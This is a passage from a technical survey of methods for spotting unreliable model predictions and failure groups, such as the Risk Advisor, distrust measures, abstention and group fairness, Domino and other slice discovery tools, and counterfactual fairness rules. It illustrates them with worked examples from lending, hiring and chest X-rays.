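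Another weakness is that the Risk Advisor learns from the base model's errors on the training data. If the base model has almost memorised those data, there are few errors to learn from.

Lahoti and colleagues first tested the three components on artificial data. They fitted a straight-line classifier to two concentric circles, left one cluster of cases out of another model's training data, and added noise to a third dataset. In each test, the component meant to detect that kind of problem was high where the errors occurred. They then ran tests on nine real datasets with six types of base model. The figures below are the chance that a randomly chosen error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Trust Score, an earlier method, compares a case's distance from training cases of the predicted class with its distance from those of other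 classes.

| Data and base model | Model's own confidence | Trust Score | Risk Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), neural network | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Census income, random forest | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Law school records, logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Wine quality, neural network | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Heart disease, random forest | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

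The Risk Advisor usually did best, but for most of the neural networks it improved on the model's own confidence by only one or two hundredths. The wine model was an exception, as it was trained only on white wine and the test included red.

Lahoti and colleagues also used that dataset and three others to test whether the lack-of-data component could recognise unfamiliar cases. It separated red wine from white well, scoring between 0.81 and 0.91 depending on the base model. With census models trained only on men, it scored between 0.48 and 0.57 at picking out the women in the test data, which is close to guessing. The 0.48 contradicts their claim that the component always beat chance. Three of the four census models were on average more confident about the women than about the men, so a confidence threshold would not have helped either. A lender therefore can't count on such a score to reveal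 that a whole group was missing from the training data.

The component was more useful for choosing which new cases to learn from. On the heart disease data, retraining on the 20% of reserve cases with the most promising scores raised accuracy on the unfamiliar patients from about 60% to 90%. With other ways of choosing cases, accuracy leveled off at around 70%, even with twice as many cases.

### Distrust measures look only at the data

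One can also ignore the model and look at the training data around each case. *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2022) proposed *distrust measures*, which are high when the nearby data are too sparse or their outcomes too mixed to support a prediction by any model. The final version, *Reliability evaluation of individual predictions* (Shahbazi and Asudeh, 2024), renames them strongRU and weakRU, where RU stands for "representation and uncertainty".

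To measure sparseness, the software finds the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest training case, with k usually set to 10. It does the same for every training case and works out r, the share of training cases whose distance is no larger than the new one's. A high r means the new case is unusually isolated. The probability that it is an outlier is

P_o = Φ( (r − μ) / σ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is 1 minus the share of outliers the user expects in the data, and σ reflects how unsure the user is about that share. In Shahbazi and Asudeh's worked example, r is 0.9, the user expects 20% outliers and σ is 0.1. This gives Φ(1), or 0.84.

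For yes-or-no outcomes, the mixedness P_u is the entropy of the outcomes among the k nearest training cases. If seven of an applicant's ten nearest neighbours repaid and three defaulted, P_u is 0.88. The two measures combine these numbers:

strong distrust = P_o × P_u = 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.74

weak distrust = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u = 0.98

Strong distrust is high only if the case is isolated and its neighbours also had mixed outcomes, while either problem alone raises weak distrust. If all ten neighbours had repaid, strong distrust would be 0 and weak distrust 0.84. Shahbazi and Asudeh compare the weak measure to a yellow flag and the strong one to a red flag. The software can also show which problem caused the warning. A banker who ignores a prediction could then justify the decision by pointing out that the training data contain too few similar applicants.

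The results depend heavily on the settings, even though they look like probabilities. P_u is 0.47 even when nine of ten neighbours had the same outcome. With the default settings in the experiments (10% outliers and a σ of 0.1), P_o can't exceed 0.84, however strange the case, because r can't be more than 1.

In tests on several datasets, Shahbazi and Asudeh sorted cases into bands by distrust and found that models did worse as distrust rose. On census income data, the correlation with accuracy was −0.88 for both strong and weak distrust. On house prices, the correlation with squared error was 0.91 for strong distrust and 0.70 for weak. These correlations are between band averages, so they don't show how often an individual flag is right. In many of the tests, the researchers had also moved outliers from the training data to the test data, which made unfamiliar cases more common than usual.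 They got similar results when they left the outliers in the training data.

In an artificial dataset with three clusters, weak distrust was high for a point far from all three, which the other methods did not flag as uncertain. The classifier was almost certain of its answer, and conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of plausible answers, returned just one.

But because the measures don't use the model, they can't detect a bad model in a region with plenty of clear data. The straight-line classifier fitted to concentric circles makes many errors among tightly packed cases that all have the same outcome, where distrust would be close to zero. Shahbazi and Asudeh recommend using their measures alongside model-based ones. The measures also require a sensible way to calculate the distance between cases. For images or text, they depend on the quality of the *embeddings*, lists of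 numbers that represent items so that similar ones are close together.

### Abstaining can help one group more than another

Withholding a model's uncertain predictions can improve its average accuracy without benefiting everyone. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five image and text datasets in which a misleading clue often points to the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat the condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis.

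As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group did not always rise. It fell on a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair colour. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

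Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence if its prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at 0, for a probability of 50%, and has no upper limit. With a cut-off of τ, the model abstains on every case whose margin lies between −τ and τ. Accuracy on the rest is

Pr[ margin ≥ τ ] / ( Pr[ margin ≥ τ ] + Pr[ margin ≤ −τ ] )

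Suppose the margins in three groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages. A cut-off of 1, equivalent to a probability of about 88%, has these effects:

| Group | Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| B | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| C | −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

Groups A and B both improve, but the gap between them grows from 24 points to 27. In group C, the model is more confident when wrong than when right, so the cut-off removes 78% of its right answers but only 55% of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that when the distribution of margins is symmetric and has a suitable shape, such as a bell curve, abstaining always raises accuracy that starts above 50% and always lowers accuracy that starts below 50%.

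They also tested whether the models did worse for the weakest group than they would have if abstention ignored groups. For each cut-off, they kept as many right and as many wrong predictions as the model had, but drew each kind at random from all the model's predictions of that kind. The weakest group fared better under this random selection than under selection by the model's confidence.

Coverage is also unequal. In the table, the model makes predictions for 52% of cases in group A and 33% in group B, so a larger share of group B's cases goes to a person. Ruggieri and Pugnana note that people whose cases a model abstains on may face a delay or get no decision.

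### Training a model so that every group benefits

Because the problem starts with unequal accuracy between groups, Jones and colleagues tried to reduce that inequality before the models abstained on any cases. They used a training method called group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Accuracy for the worst group then rose consistently as the models abstained more. The method requires group labels for the training cases but not for new ones.

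The same problem occurs when a model predicts a number. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021) predicted people's annual medical expenses and abstained when the estimated variance was high. As they abstained more often, the remaining predictions improved for women, who made up about two-thirds of the data, and got worse for men.

An artificial example shows how this can happen. The majority is 90% of the population, and its outcomes become more variable as some attribute x₂ rises from 0 to 1. The minority's outcomes become less variable. Ignoring parts that are the same for both groups, the variances are

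majority: 0.15 x₂

minority: 0.15 (1 − x₂)

everyone together: 0.9 × 0.15 x₂ + 0.1 × 0.15 (1 − x₂) = 0.015 + 0.12 x₂

A model that isn't given group membership can estimate only the combined variance, which rises with x₂. It therefore keeps the cases with low x₂, which are the least predictable ones for the minority.

Shah and colleagues propose a requirement called *monotonic selective risk*, under which the average squared error must not rise for any group when the model abstains more. They prove that a model meets this requirement if it predicts from a summary of each case and, among people with the same summary, the outcome has the same average and variance in every group. Their training method adds a penalty if a predictor fitted to a person's own group does better than one fitted to a group picked at random, since that means group membership still carries information.

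On data about crime in US communities, this reduced a measure of error across all coverage levels from 0.0345 to 0.0296 for communities with a larger black population, while the error for the others rose slightly, from 0.0040 to 0.0045. But the requirement doesn't stop gaps from growing. In the sentence task, predictions for both groups improved as the model abstained, and the gap between the groups still widened.

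### FairlyUncertain finds no reliable effect on fairness

A model can also treat groups unequally in the answers it gives, regardless of its accuracy. Rosenblatt and Witter (2024) built a benchmark, *FairlyUncertain*, to test how uncertainty estimates affect several fairness measures. For yes-or-no predictions, they used five datasets and withheld the most uncertain cases at various rates.

The simplest uncertainty estimate the researchers compared was also the best. If a model gives a probability p of "yes", this estimate is √(p(1 − p)), which ranks cases in the same order as the model's own confidence. Two more complicated methods train many models and count how often they disagree. When the researchers changed the maximum depth of the decision trees, these methods gave some people drastically different scores, even though accuracy barely changed. Whether such a person was flagged could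 therefore depend on an arbitrary technical choice.

On an income dataset, the simple estimate reduced the error rate from 22% to 18% while the model still answered 83% of cases. The difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions rose from 18 to 19 percentage points. Across the datasets and abstention rates, this difference sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, much as it did when Rosenblatt and Witter withheld cases at random. Equalised odds, which compares error rates between groups, was similarly unpredictable.

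An algorithm designed to equalise positive predictions across groups reduced the difference on the income data to about 3 percentage points without abstaining, with an error rate of 23%. But the gap between groups in how often a positive prediction was correct grew from 6 points to 24. A lender that withholds uncertain predictions therefore has to choose a kind of fairness and check separately whether the remaining predictions meet it.

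## Finding failure groups in images and text

A model receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. SliceLine could search for rules about those values, but "the pixel in row 40, column 112 is dark" doesn't describe any kind of patient. Similarly, a rule about the ninth word of a product review doesn't describe any kind of review. Some images come with a table of facts, such as the patient's age. Rule search can use these to find a group where the model fails, but only if someone recorded the fact that distinguishes the group.

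Often nobody has recorded the feature that defines a failure group. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that rely on the presence of a chest tube to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays, and so often miss patients who have no tube. A hospital's records may not show which X-rays include a tube.

Developers often look through a model's mistakes by hand. *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues) shows all 155 mistakes that a standard image classifier made when picking out cars among 50,000 photographs, and it is hard to see a pattern in them. A *slice discovery method* automatically groups errors into coherent slices without being told the groups in advance.

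### An embedding in place of columns

These methods replace the missing columns with an embedding. A neural network processes an image in layers, and the last layer before the answer outputs a list of perhaps 512 numbers that can serve as the embedding. Images that the network treats alike get similar embeddings. The embedding can also come from another model. CLIP, a popular choice, was trained on 400 million captioned images to place images and text in the same space, so a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog".

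Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) give a good argument for using the model's own embedding in *No Subclass Left Behind*. The model's answer depends only on the embedding, so if X-rays with and without drains had the same distribution of embeddings, the model would do equally well on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the two distributions differ, though the difference can be hard to detect. When Eyuboglu and colleagues planted slices in trained image classifiers, they recovered more of the slices with CLIP than with the classifier's own embedding. CLIP's advantage was much smaller when the model relied on a shortcut like the drain, presumably because the model's embedding then has to record the shortcut.

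Most methods embed the held-out cases, group them by both similarity and error, and describe each group. They use both because grouping by similarity alone may produce a set of similar X-rays on which the model does as well as usual, while sorting by error alone produces cases with little in common. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked at the Amazon reviews on which a sentiment model did worst and found that almost all were mislabelled, such as a four- or five-star review complaining that a CD was a waste of money.

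GEORGE, Sohoni and colleagues' method, clusters the cases of each true class separately in the model's own embedding. It treats the clusters as estimates of hidden subclasses and retrains the model to do well on the cluster where it performs worst. It is mainly meant to repair the model, and it divides up all the data, including parts where the model does well.

Spotlight searches only for high-loss groups, by placing a soft-edged sphere in the embedding space and moving and resizing it to maximise the average loss inside. The sphere must hold a minimum share of the data (2% for images and 5% for other data in the experiments) so that it doesn't shrink onto a few outliers. Spotlight then gives less weight to the losses it has already covered and searches again. On the Amazon reviews, its first sphere contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because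 it was trained only on English. d'Eon and colleagues recognised the pattern by listing words that were unusually common in the group. *Discover, Explanation, Improvement* (2022) similarly describes failure groups in text using linguistic features that occur much more often inside a group than outside it.

### How Domino forms its slices

Domino became the standard method for comparison. It assumes that each held-out case belongs to one of 25 hidden slices. Each slice has a typical location and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. For a case with embedding z, label y and prediction ŷ, the fit with slice j is

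P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here P(j) is the slice's share of the data, P(z | j) is a bell-shaped density, and γ is a weight that the user chooses. Domino adds up the fit over all the slices, takes the logarithm and sums over all cases. To maximise this total, it alternates between working out how likely each case is to belong to each slice and updating each slice's location and mixes to match its likely members.

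Domino's formula contains no term for error, but it can still find a slice of errors when many cases that look alike have the label "collapsed" and the prediction "healthy". Domino tends to separate missed collapses from false alarms, while Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be the same for both. Domino also starts each slice with cases that nearly all share one combination of label and prediction.

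The weight γ sets how much a shared error counts relative to a similar appearance. Suppose the model missed a collapsed lung, and the X-ray could belong to either of two slices of equal size that contain only collapsed lungs. The image fits slice A 100 times better than slice B. But the model predicts "healthy" for 20% of the cases in A and 80% of those in B, so the prediction fits B four times better than A.

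| γ | Fit of the image (A to B) | Fit of the prediction (B to A) | Likely slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | A (99%) |
| 1 | 100 | 4 | A (96%) |
| 10 | 100 | about 1,050,000 | B (over 99.9%) |

A low γ gives slices that look coherent but may have ordinary error rates, while a high γ gives slices full of errors that may have little in common. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10 in their experiments and advise lowering it if the slices seem incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them. In their walkthrough they used 40 for cars and 20 for neckties, so no single setting seems to suit every task.

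Many of the 25 slices will contain mostly correct predictions, so Domino keeps only the slices with the largest gap between labels and predictions, summed over all classes. If 90% of a slice's patients have a collapsed lung and the model predicts one for 20%, the gap is |0.9 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.8| = 1.4. But a slice with equal numbers of misses and false alarms scores zero, even if every prediction in it is wrong. Starting from a single type of error makes such slices less likely.

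### How Domino picks a description

CLIP embeds text and images in the same space, so Domino can describe a slice in words. It averages the embeddings of the slice's images, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best match for a slice of car photos would often be "a photo of a car".

In a simplified example, an embedding has just two numbers, one for how car-like an image is and one for how much of it shows an interior. The slice averages (0.9, 0.6) and cars in general average (0.9, 0.1), so the difference is (0, 0.5). Domino scores a phrase by multiplying each number in the phrase's embedding by the matching number in this difference and adding the results.

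| Phrase | Embedding | Score before subtraction | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| a car | (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| a dashboard | (0.3, 0.95) | 0.84 | 0.48 |

On the real car detector, Domino found a slice of cars that the model had mostly missed and described it as photos taken from inside a car. Other slices showed vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, and one had no visible theme. In tests, Domino missed more than 60% of planted slices.

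The phrases come from a list. For everyday photographs, it contained 10,000 phrases built from common words. For X-rays, Eyuboglu and colleagues used sentences from doctors' reports. Because CLIP represents medical images poorly, they had to train new embeddings on tens of thousands of X-rays paired with reports. They also warn that embeddings learned from the web may make problems with under-represented groups harder to find.

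Simply sorting cases by label and prediction sometimes finds failure groups better than a more complex method does. Suppose a hospital tests its model on 1,000 patients with collapsed lungs. The model detects the collapse in 760 of the 800 patients with a drain and 120 of the 200 without one. Patients without drains are 20% of the total but two-thirds of the misses (80 of 120), so listing the misses produces a group made up mostly of these patients. In the experiments on shortcuts like this one, sorting by label and prediction recovered the planted slices better than Domino's mixture model did.

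### From a slice to a warning

In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a simpler method, PlaneSpot. For the images in each true class, it reduces the model's embedding to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence in that class as a third, and clusters the result. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so the hospital's 200 drain-free patients would score 0.4 × 80 = 32. People can also plot two of the dimensions and inspect the clusters themselves.

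Plumb and colleagues also warn that all such methods, because they favour errors, may return only the failures from a larger group. If a model is right about 90% of photos of zebras with people, a method might return just the 10% it gets wrong, and a user would conclude that the model always fails on such photos. In the hospital's case, a slice made up of the 80 misses would suggest an error rate of 100%, when the rate for collapsed lungs without drains is 40%. Correcting this requires collecting all the held-out cases that match the description and recalculating the error rate.

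GEORGE and PlaneSpot work within one true class, and Domino uses the true label to decide which slice a case belongs to, but a doctor, unlike the developer, doesn't yet know the true label of a new case. Suppose the hospital's test also includes 9,000 healthy lungs, none with a drain, and the model classifies 8,900 of them correctly. The doctor can recognise an X-ray that has no drain and that the model classifies as healthy. Of the 8,980 such X-rays, 80 are misclassified. This error rate of 0.9% is lower than the model's overall rate of 2.2%, and if all these X-rays were flagged, the doctor would soon learn to ignore flags.

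The discovery is still valuable because it shows that when a doctor already suspects a collapsed lung in a patient without a chest drain, a negative result from the model is only weak evidence against it. A sentence in the training materials would convey this better than a flag.

### Making coherence part of the objective

Domino does not directly measure whether the cases in a slice resemble one another. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) define such a measure in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* and use it in their search for slices. Their method links each held-out case to its nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP's. The *manifold compactness* of a slice is the average number of links per case that lead to other cases in the slice.

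Counting links takes account of the shape of the data. Images tend to lie on a curved surface within the embedding space, so two points can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface. Yu and colleagues tested this on celebrity photographs, where a narrower group, such as blond men, should be more coherent than all blond people. Compactness rose every time they narrowed a group, while variance, which uses straight-line distances, sometimes rose when it should have fallen.

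The method gives each case i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ + λ Σ Σ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the case and qᵢⱼ is 1 if case j is among the nearest neighbours of case i and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to at most a chosen share of the dataset, and the cases with the highest weights form the slice. Suppose there is room for four images. Four scattered ones have a total loss of 3.6 and two links, and four neighbouring ones have a total loss of 3.0 and eight links. If λ is 0, the scattered images win. At 0.2, they score 4.0 and the neighbours score 4.6. The user still has to choose between coherence and error, as with Domino's γ, but both terms are now explicit.

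The method needs only a loss for each case, so it also works on models that aren't classifiers. For a system that detects pedestrians and traffic lights, it found a group of scenes photographed at night. For a text model that had to recognise toxic comments, it found a slice of toxic comments on which the model was right 25% of the time, compared with 61% for all toxic comments. The comments in this slice were mostly positive about minorities, which the model seems to have associated with harmless comments.

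A coherent slice can still lead to a poor description. In one slice of chest X-rays from ill patients, the sampled images were all frontal views, and the model was right on 31.5% of the slice, compared with 45.5% of all ill patients. But the slice may contain only the frontal views the model handles worst, so the model may not do badly on frontal views in general.

### Asking a language model what might be wrong

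Other recent methods start with a guess in words and test it. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which works on image classifiers, takes its guesses from existing text such as radiology reports. It first learns to convert the classifier's embeddings into a space shared by images and text. For the collapsed lungs, it averages the converted embeddings of the X-rays the classifier got right, subtracts the average for those it got wrong, and retrieves the 100 sentences closest to the difference. Many of these mentioned chest tubes. A language model reads only these sentences, not the images, and proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on. For each attribute, LADDER then scores every X-ray by its similarity to sentences about that attribute. Low-scoring X-rays, which in the chest tube example presumably lack a tube, count as a failure group if their error rate is at least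 10% above that for the whole class.

The hospital could compute this score for a new X-ray without knowing the diagnosis. But LADDER can discover only problems that are mentioned in a report or caption or reflected in the image file's metadata.

In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera return to searching for rules. They convert each image into a list of objects with their properties, then run software that learns logical rules that match the images the model got wrong but not those it got right. The rules are easy to read, but they can use only the properties on the list.

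A street photograph may contain twenty objects, of which the model misses one. Marking the whole image as an error would hide the cause among the nineteen others. GH-ESD, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, describe, therefore tests hypotheses on individual objects. A language model lists situations that are likely to be difficult, such as a bicycle lying on the ground, and also composes hypotheses from captions of objects in the dataset. A second model that handles both images and text then looks at each object, marked with a box, and answers whether the hypothesis fits. The method turns the scores z that this model gives to "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

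c = exp(z_yes) / ( exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no) )

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the score c rises. GH-ESD sorts the objects with c above 0.5, slides a window along them and fits a straight line to error against c in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. In the published examples, it accepted "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", because errors didn't rise steadily with the score. It couldn't confirm a hypothesis about cars largely hidden by trees because there were too few examples.

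The test uses the steepest of many slopes, so it is easy to pass by chance. In a window of five objects with scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, a single error on the fourth gives a slope of 5. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant rank correlation. It did about as well on their benchmark and seems safer.

GH-ESD gives people much less to read than searching combinations of tags does. It returned 102 slices on the benchmark, while a tag-based method returned 3,666. Tags such as "bicycle" and "hidden" also can't express that a person is standing in front of the bicycle.

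### CB-SLICE and the model's own concepts

All these methods take their descriptions from something other than the model that made the mistake. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that such descriptions only approximate the source of the error and can be misleading. It works with *concept bottleneck models*, which have two parts. The first part takes an image and gives a probability for each of a list of named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background". The second predicts the class from those probabilities alone. Researchers can therefore overwrite a concept's probability, which they call an *intervention*, and see how the prediction changes.

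CB-SLICE begins with the held-out images that the model got wrong and scores each concept by how much it affects the answer:

T = (1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁

Here c is the concept's predicted probability, and D₀ and D₁ measure how far the model's answer moves when the concept is set to "absent" or "present". Both are Kullback–Leibler divergences, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Suppose a model gives a bird an 80% chance of being a waterbird and a 70% chance of being medium-sized. Setting "medium size" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 30%, and setting it to present raises it to 90%. Then D₀ is 0.58, D₁ is 0.04 and T is 0.20. A concept that hardly moves the answer scores close to 0. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each true class and keeps the few concepts that score highest. Konforti and colleagues call these concepts "error-prone", although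 the score measures a concept's influence on the answer, not whether the model predicted the concept correctly.

Next, CB-SLICE clusters the errors using only the selected concepts. It converts each probability c to a *logit*, log(c / (1 − c)), so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.99 becomes 4.6. It then fits a mixture model like Domino's, with two additional terms that reward slices whose members share true concepts and predicted concepts. For example, a slice might contain small landbirds that the model classified as medium-sized.

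To explain a slice, CB-SLICE intervenes again, changing one concept at a time and measuring how much this alters the probability that an image belongs to the slice. The concepts with the largest effect become the slice's keywords, each marked as present or absent and as correctly or wrongly predicted. This step identifies what sets the slice apart, which isn't necessarily what caused the wrong answer; the first step provides the link to the answer.

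Finally, the method ranks the slices so that people can look at the most informative ones first:

score = ρ × ½ × ( M + (1 + S) / 2 )

M is 1 if the model gives every image in the slice the same wrong answer and 0 if its answers are spread evenly over the classes. S is the average similarity of the images to the slice's centre, from −1 to 1. ρ is a factor below 1 that reduces the scores of small slices. With M = 0.5, S = 0.8 and ρ = 0.9, the score is 0.63.

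The keywords can separate two kinds of failure. In one slice, the model misjudged the size of landbirds and so classified them as waterbirds, which made up about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data. In another, the model recognised that a person was blond and didn't have a big nose but still got the person's sex wrong. Only 1.5% of the men in the data fitted that description, compared with 22% of the women. The first problem requires better recognition of size, while more training images of such men should help with the second.

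CB-SLICE uses only errors, so the warning from Plumb and colleagues applies especially to it. The bird model was right about roughly 80% of landbirds photographed on water, a group already known to be difficult. If all of these photos were flagged, about four out of five flags would be unnecessary.

### Does the description need to give the real cause?

Konforti and colleagues' criticism of outside descriptions is sound in principle. Domino picks its phrase using CLIP's embeddings of the images, without using the base model. If photos of car interiors are also darker than other car photos, Domino might pick "interior" even though darkness caused the errors. LADDER is less prone to this because it starts from the classifier's own embedding, but a language model still picks the attribute that the retrieved sentences share.

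There is little direct evidence. Konforti and colleagues compare keywords on a few example slices. For one slice of women whom the model had misclassified, Domino's description step produced "man" and another method produced "native". Both descriptions are bad, but a few examples aren't enough to establish how often such mistakes happen.

A doctor who learns that the model misses collapsed lungs in patients without drains can act on this even if the real cause is something that usually accompanies a drain, such as the patient's position. One can check the description without knowing the cause, by counting the model's errors on held-out X-rays that fit it. The description "man" fails even this check, since it would send the warning to the wrong people. The cause matters more when someone wants to repair the model or use it in another hospital, where drains and positions may no longer go together.

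CB-SLICE addresses the problem, but someone has to label the training images with concepts, which is a lot of work. The bird data had 112 labels for parts of the bird and the background, and the face data had 39 attributes. For a dataset of cats and dogs, the researchers generated most of the labels with software, which again makes the explanation depend on an outside tool. If "chest drain" isn't on the list of concepts, CB-SLICE can't use it as a keyword, just as a rule can't use a column that the lender never recorded.

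Most hospitals and companies also don't use concept bottleneck models. They could train one to study their data, but its mistakes might differ from those of the model their staff rely on. Konforti and colleagues note that a concept model can be built on top of an existing network, and that the accuracy gap between concept models and standard ones is narrowing. CB-SLICE is a natural choice where a concept-based model is already in use. Elsewhere, letting a language model propose descriptions and testing each one on held-out data probably takes less work.

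### Slices for systems built on language models

In 2025, GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is further north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, suggest that both errors may come from a habit of associating cold places with the north. To find more examples of such a group, a person judges whether a few errors belong together, a small classifier learns from the answers, and the person then judges the cases on which the classifier is least certain. In a test on online comments, the classifier recognised one predefined group with 86% accuracy after 250 answers, about 2% of those available. Groups with telltale words, such as comments about women or Christians, were easier to learn than groups defined by readers' reactions.

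Other researchers use slices to compare models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) extends slice finding from classification to language modelling, where the possible outputs are far more varied, to locate small differences in performance between models. Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, treats test tasks as similar if the same models pass and fail them. In a test with 18 models and 2,664 tasks, about 88% of the time the method gave a higher risk score to a task that a model failed than to one it passed. On recorded attacks against AI agents, Saban found that the success rate reported by a language model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Any method that groups errors will go wrong if it relies on labels from such an unreliable judge.

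Developers can also generate new test questions instead of relying on a fixed dataset. *ProbeLLM* (2026) starts from existing benchmarks, searches for questions that a model gets wrong, and clusters the failures. Models with higher error rates had more clusters. The paper attributes this to more diverse failures, but a clustering algorithm may also find more groups just because it has more errors to sort.

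A company that changes its prompt or switches to a new model needs to know what has got worse. Average performance can rise while the system starts failing at something it used to do well, and rerunning every test is expensive. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026), a method built for agents that fix software bugs, divides the tests into slices before the change. An evolutionary search looks for slices in which the agent behaved similarly and either mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It compares behaviour using measures taken from the agent's logs, such as how far the agent jumps between stages of its work. After the change, CASPER runs a few tests from each slice, estimates from the new logs whether failure has become more likely, and ranks the slices so that developers can start with those most likely to have got worse. This consistently worked better than testing slices in random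 order.

Similar log measures might warn a programmer about a particular fix before they accept it, but CASPER would need changes first. One of its measures compares the files the agent edited with those in the known correct fix, and a new bug has no known fix.

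## Finding unfair predictions by comparing similar people

Slice discovery methods group similar cases to find errors they share. Comparing similar people who differ in a protected attribute can also reveal unfair treatment. Suppose the lender's model rejects a self-employed woman's application. To judge whether this was unfair to her, the lender needs to know whether the model would have approved a man in the same position, which an error rate can't show.

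Software can make up such a man by changing the sex on the woman's application, or it can search past applicants for similar men. *Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Remi, a tool that uses the first method. Lenders and colleagues' abstaining classifier, IFAC, uses the second. Both can withhold a suspect prediction and pass the case to a reviewer.

### Changing one attribute and whatever depends on it

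Remi needs a decision program, which can be a trained model, and a set of cases. For each person x it creates a *counterfactual* x′, the same person with a different protected attribute. Other facts may have to change too. If the software changes "male" to "female" in a census record, it must also change "husband" to "wife". It then runs the program f on both versions and labels the pair:

fair if f(x) = f(x′), unfair if f(x) ≠ f(x′)

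This doesn't require the true outcome, so the lender could also check applicants it refused.

A list of unfair pairs covers only the people in the test. To find regions, Remi trains a decision tree to predict whether a pair is fair or unfair. Each step splits the pairs on the condition that best separates the fair ones from the unfair ones. Each path that ends in a mostly unfair group becomes a rule. The rule's *confidence* is the share of matching cases that are unfair, and its *coverage* is the share of unfair cases that it matches. When a new case matches a rule, the software withholds the prediction.

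Akash and colleagues tried three layouts for the tree's training data: the original person alone, the original and the counterfactual as separate rows, and the two side by side in one row. The side-by-side layout and the original alone worked about equally well. With the side-by-side layout, a rule can use the counterfactual's attributes as well as the original person's.

### A hiring program that never sees ethnicity

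The main example is a small artificial hiring program. It uses an applicant's years of experience and the rank of their college, where a lower number is better. It hires anyone whose college rank is 5 or less, and anyone else for whom

years of experience − college rank > −5

Ethnicity doesn't appear in the program, but in the simulated population, belonging to one ethnic group adds 5 to an applicant's college rank. So when Remi changes someone's ethnicity, it also has to adjust their college rank.

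For example, an applicant from the advantaged group has a college rank of 16 and 13 years of experience. The program hires them because 13 − 16 = −3. Their counterfactual has a college rank of 21, and 13 − 21 = −8, so the program rejects the counterfactual, and Remi labels the pair unfair.

Akash and colleagues generated 30,000 applicants, and 2,250 of them would have received a different decision with the other ethnicity. Remi produced 97 rules, which together covered 98% of these cases. One rule covered 301 of them, or 13.4%. It applies when all of these conditions hold:

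- The college rank is above 14.6 and no more than 17.25.
- The applicant has more than 11.99 and no more than 14.84 years of experience.
- The counterfactual belongs to the disadvantaged group (an ethnicity value above 10.5).
- The counterfactual's college rank is above 17.85 and no more than 22.95.

The applicant with a college rank of 16 fits this rule. Nobody from the disadvantaged group does, because the rule requires the *counterfactual* to belong to that group. A reviewer using this rule would therefore see only people the program selected for hiring, and would need other rules to find the people it rejected.

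Remi needs so many rules because the unfair cases form a diagonal strip on a graph of college rank against years of experience. The program is unfair when an applicant's college rank, before any addition for ethnicity, equals their years of experience or exceeds them by less than five. A decision tree compares one attribute at a time with a fixed number, so it can only cover the strip with many small rectangles.

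The rules reduced the number of unfair decisions from 2,250 to 2. They also blocked 2,670 harmless decisions, so more than half the cases sent to a reviewer would have had the same outcome with either ethnicity. Akash and colleagues explain that fair and unfair cases can lie close together on either side of a boundary that rectangles fit badly. The number of harmless decisions blocked is still surprising, because they also report that about 99% of the cases the tree picked out were unfair.

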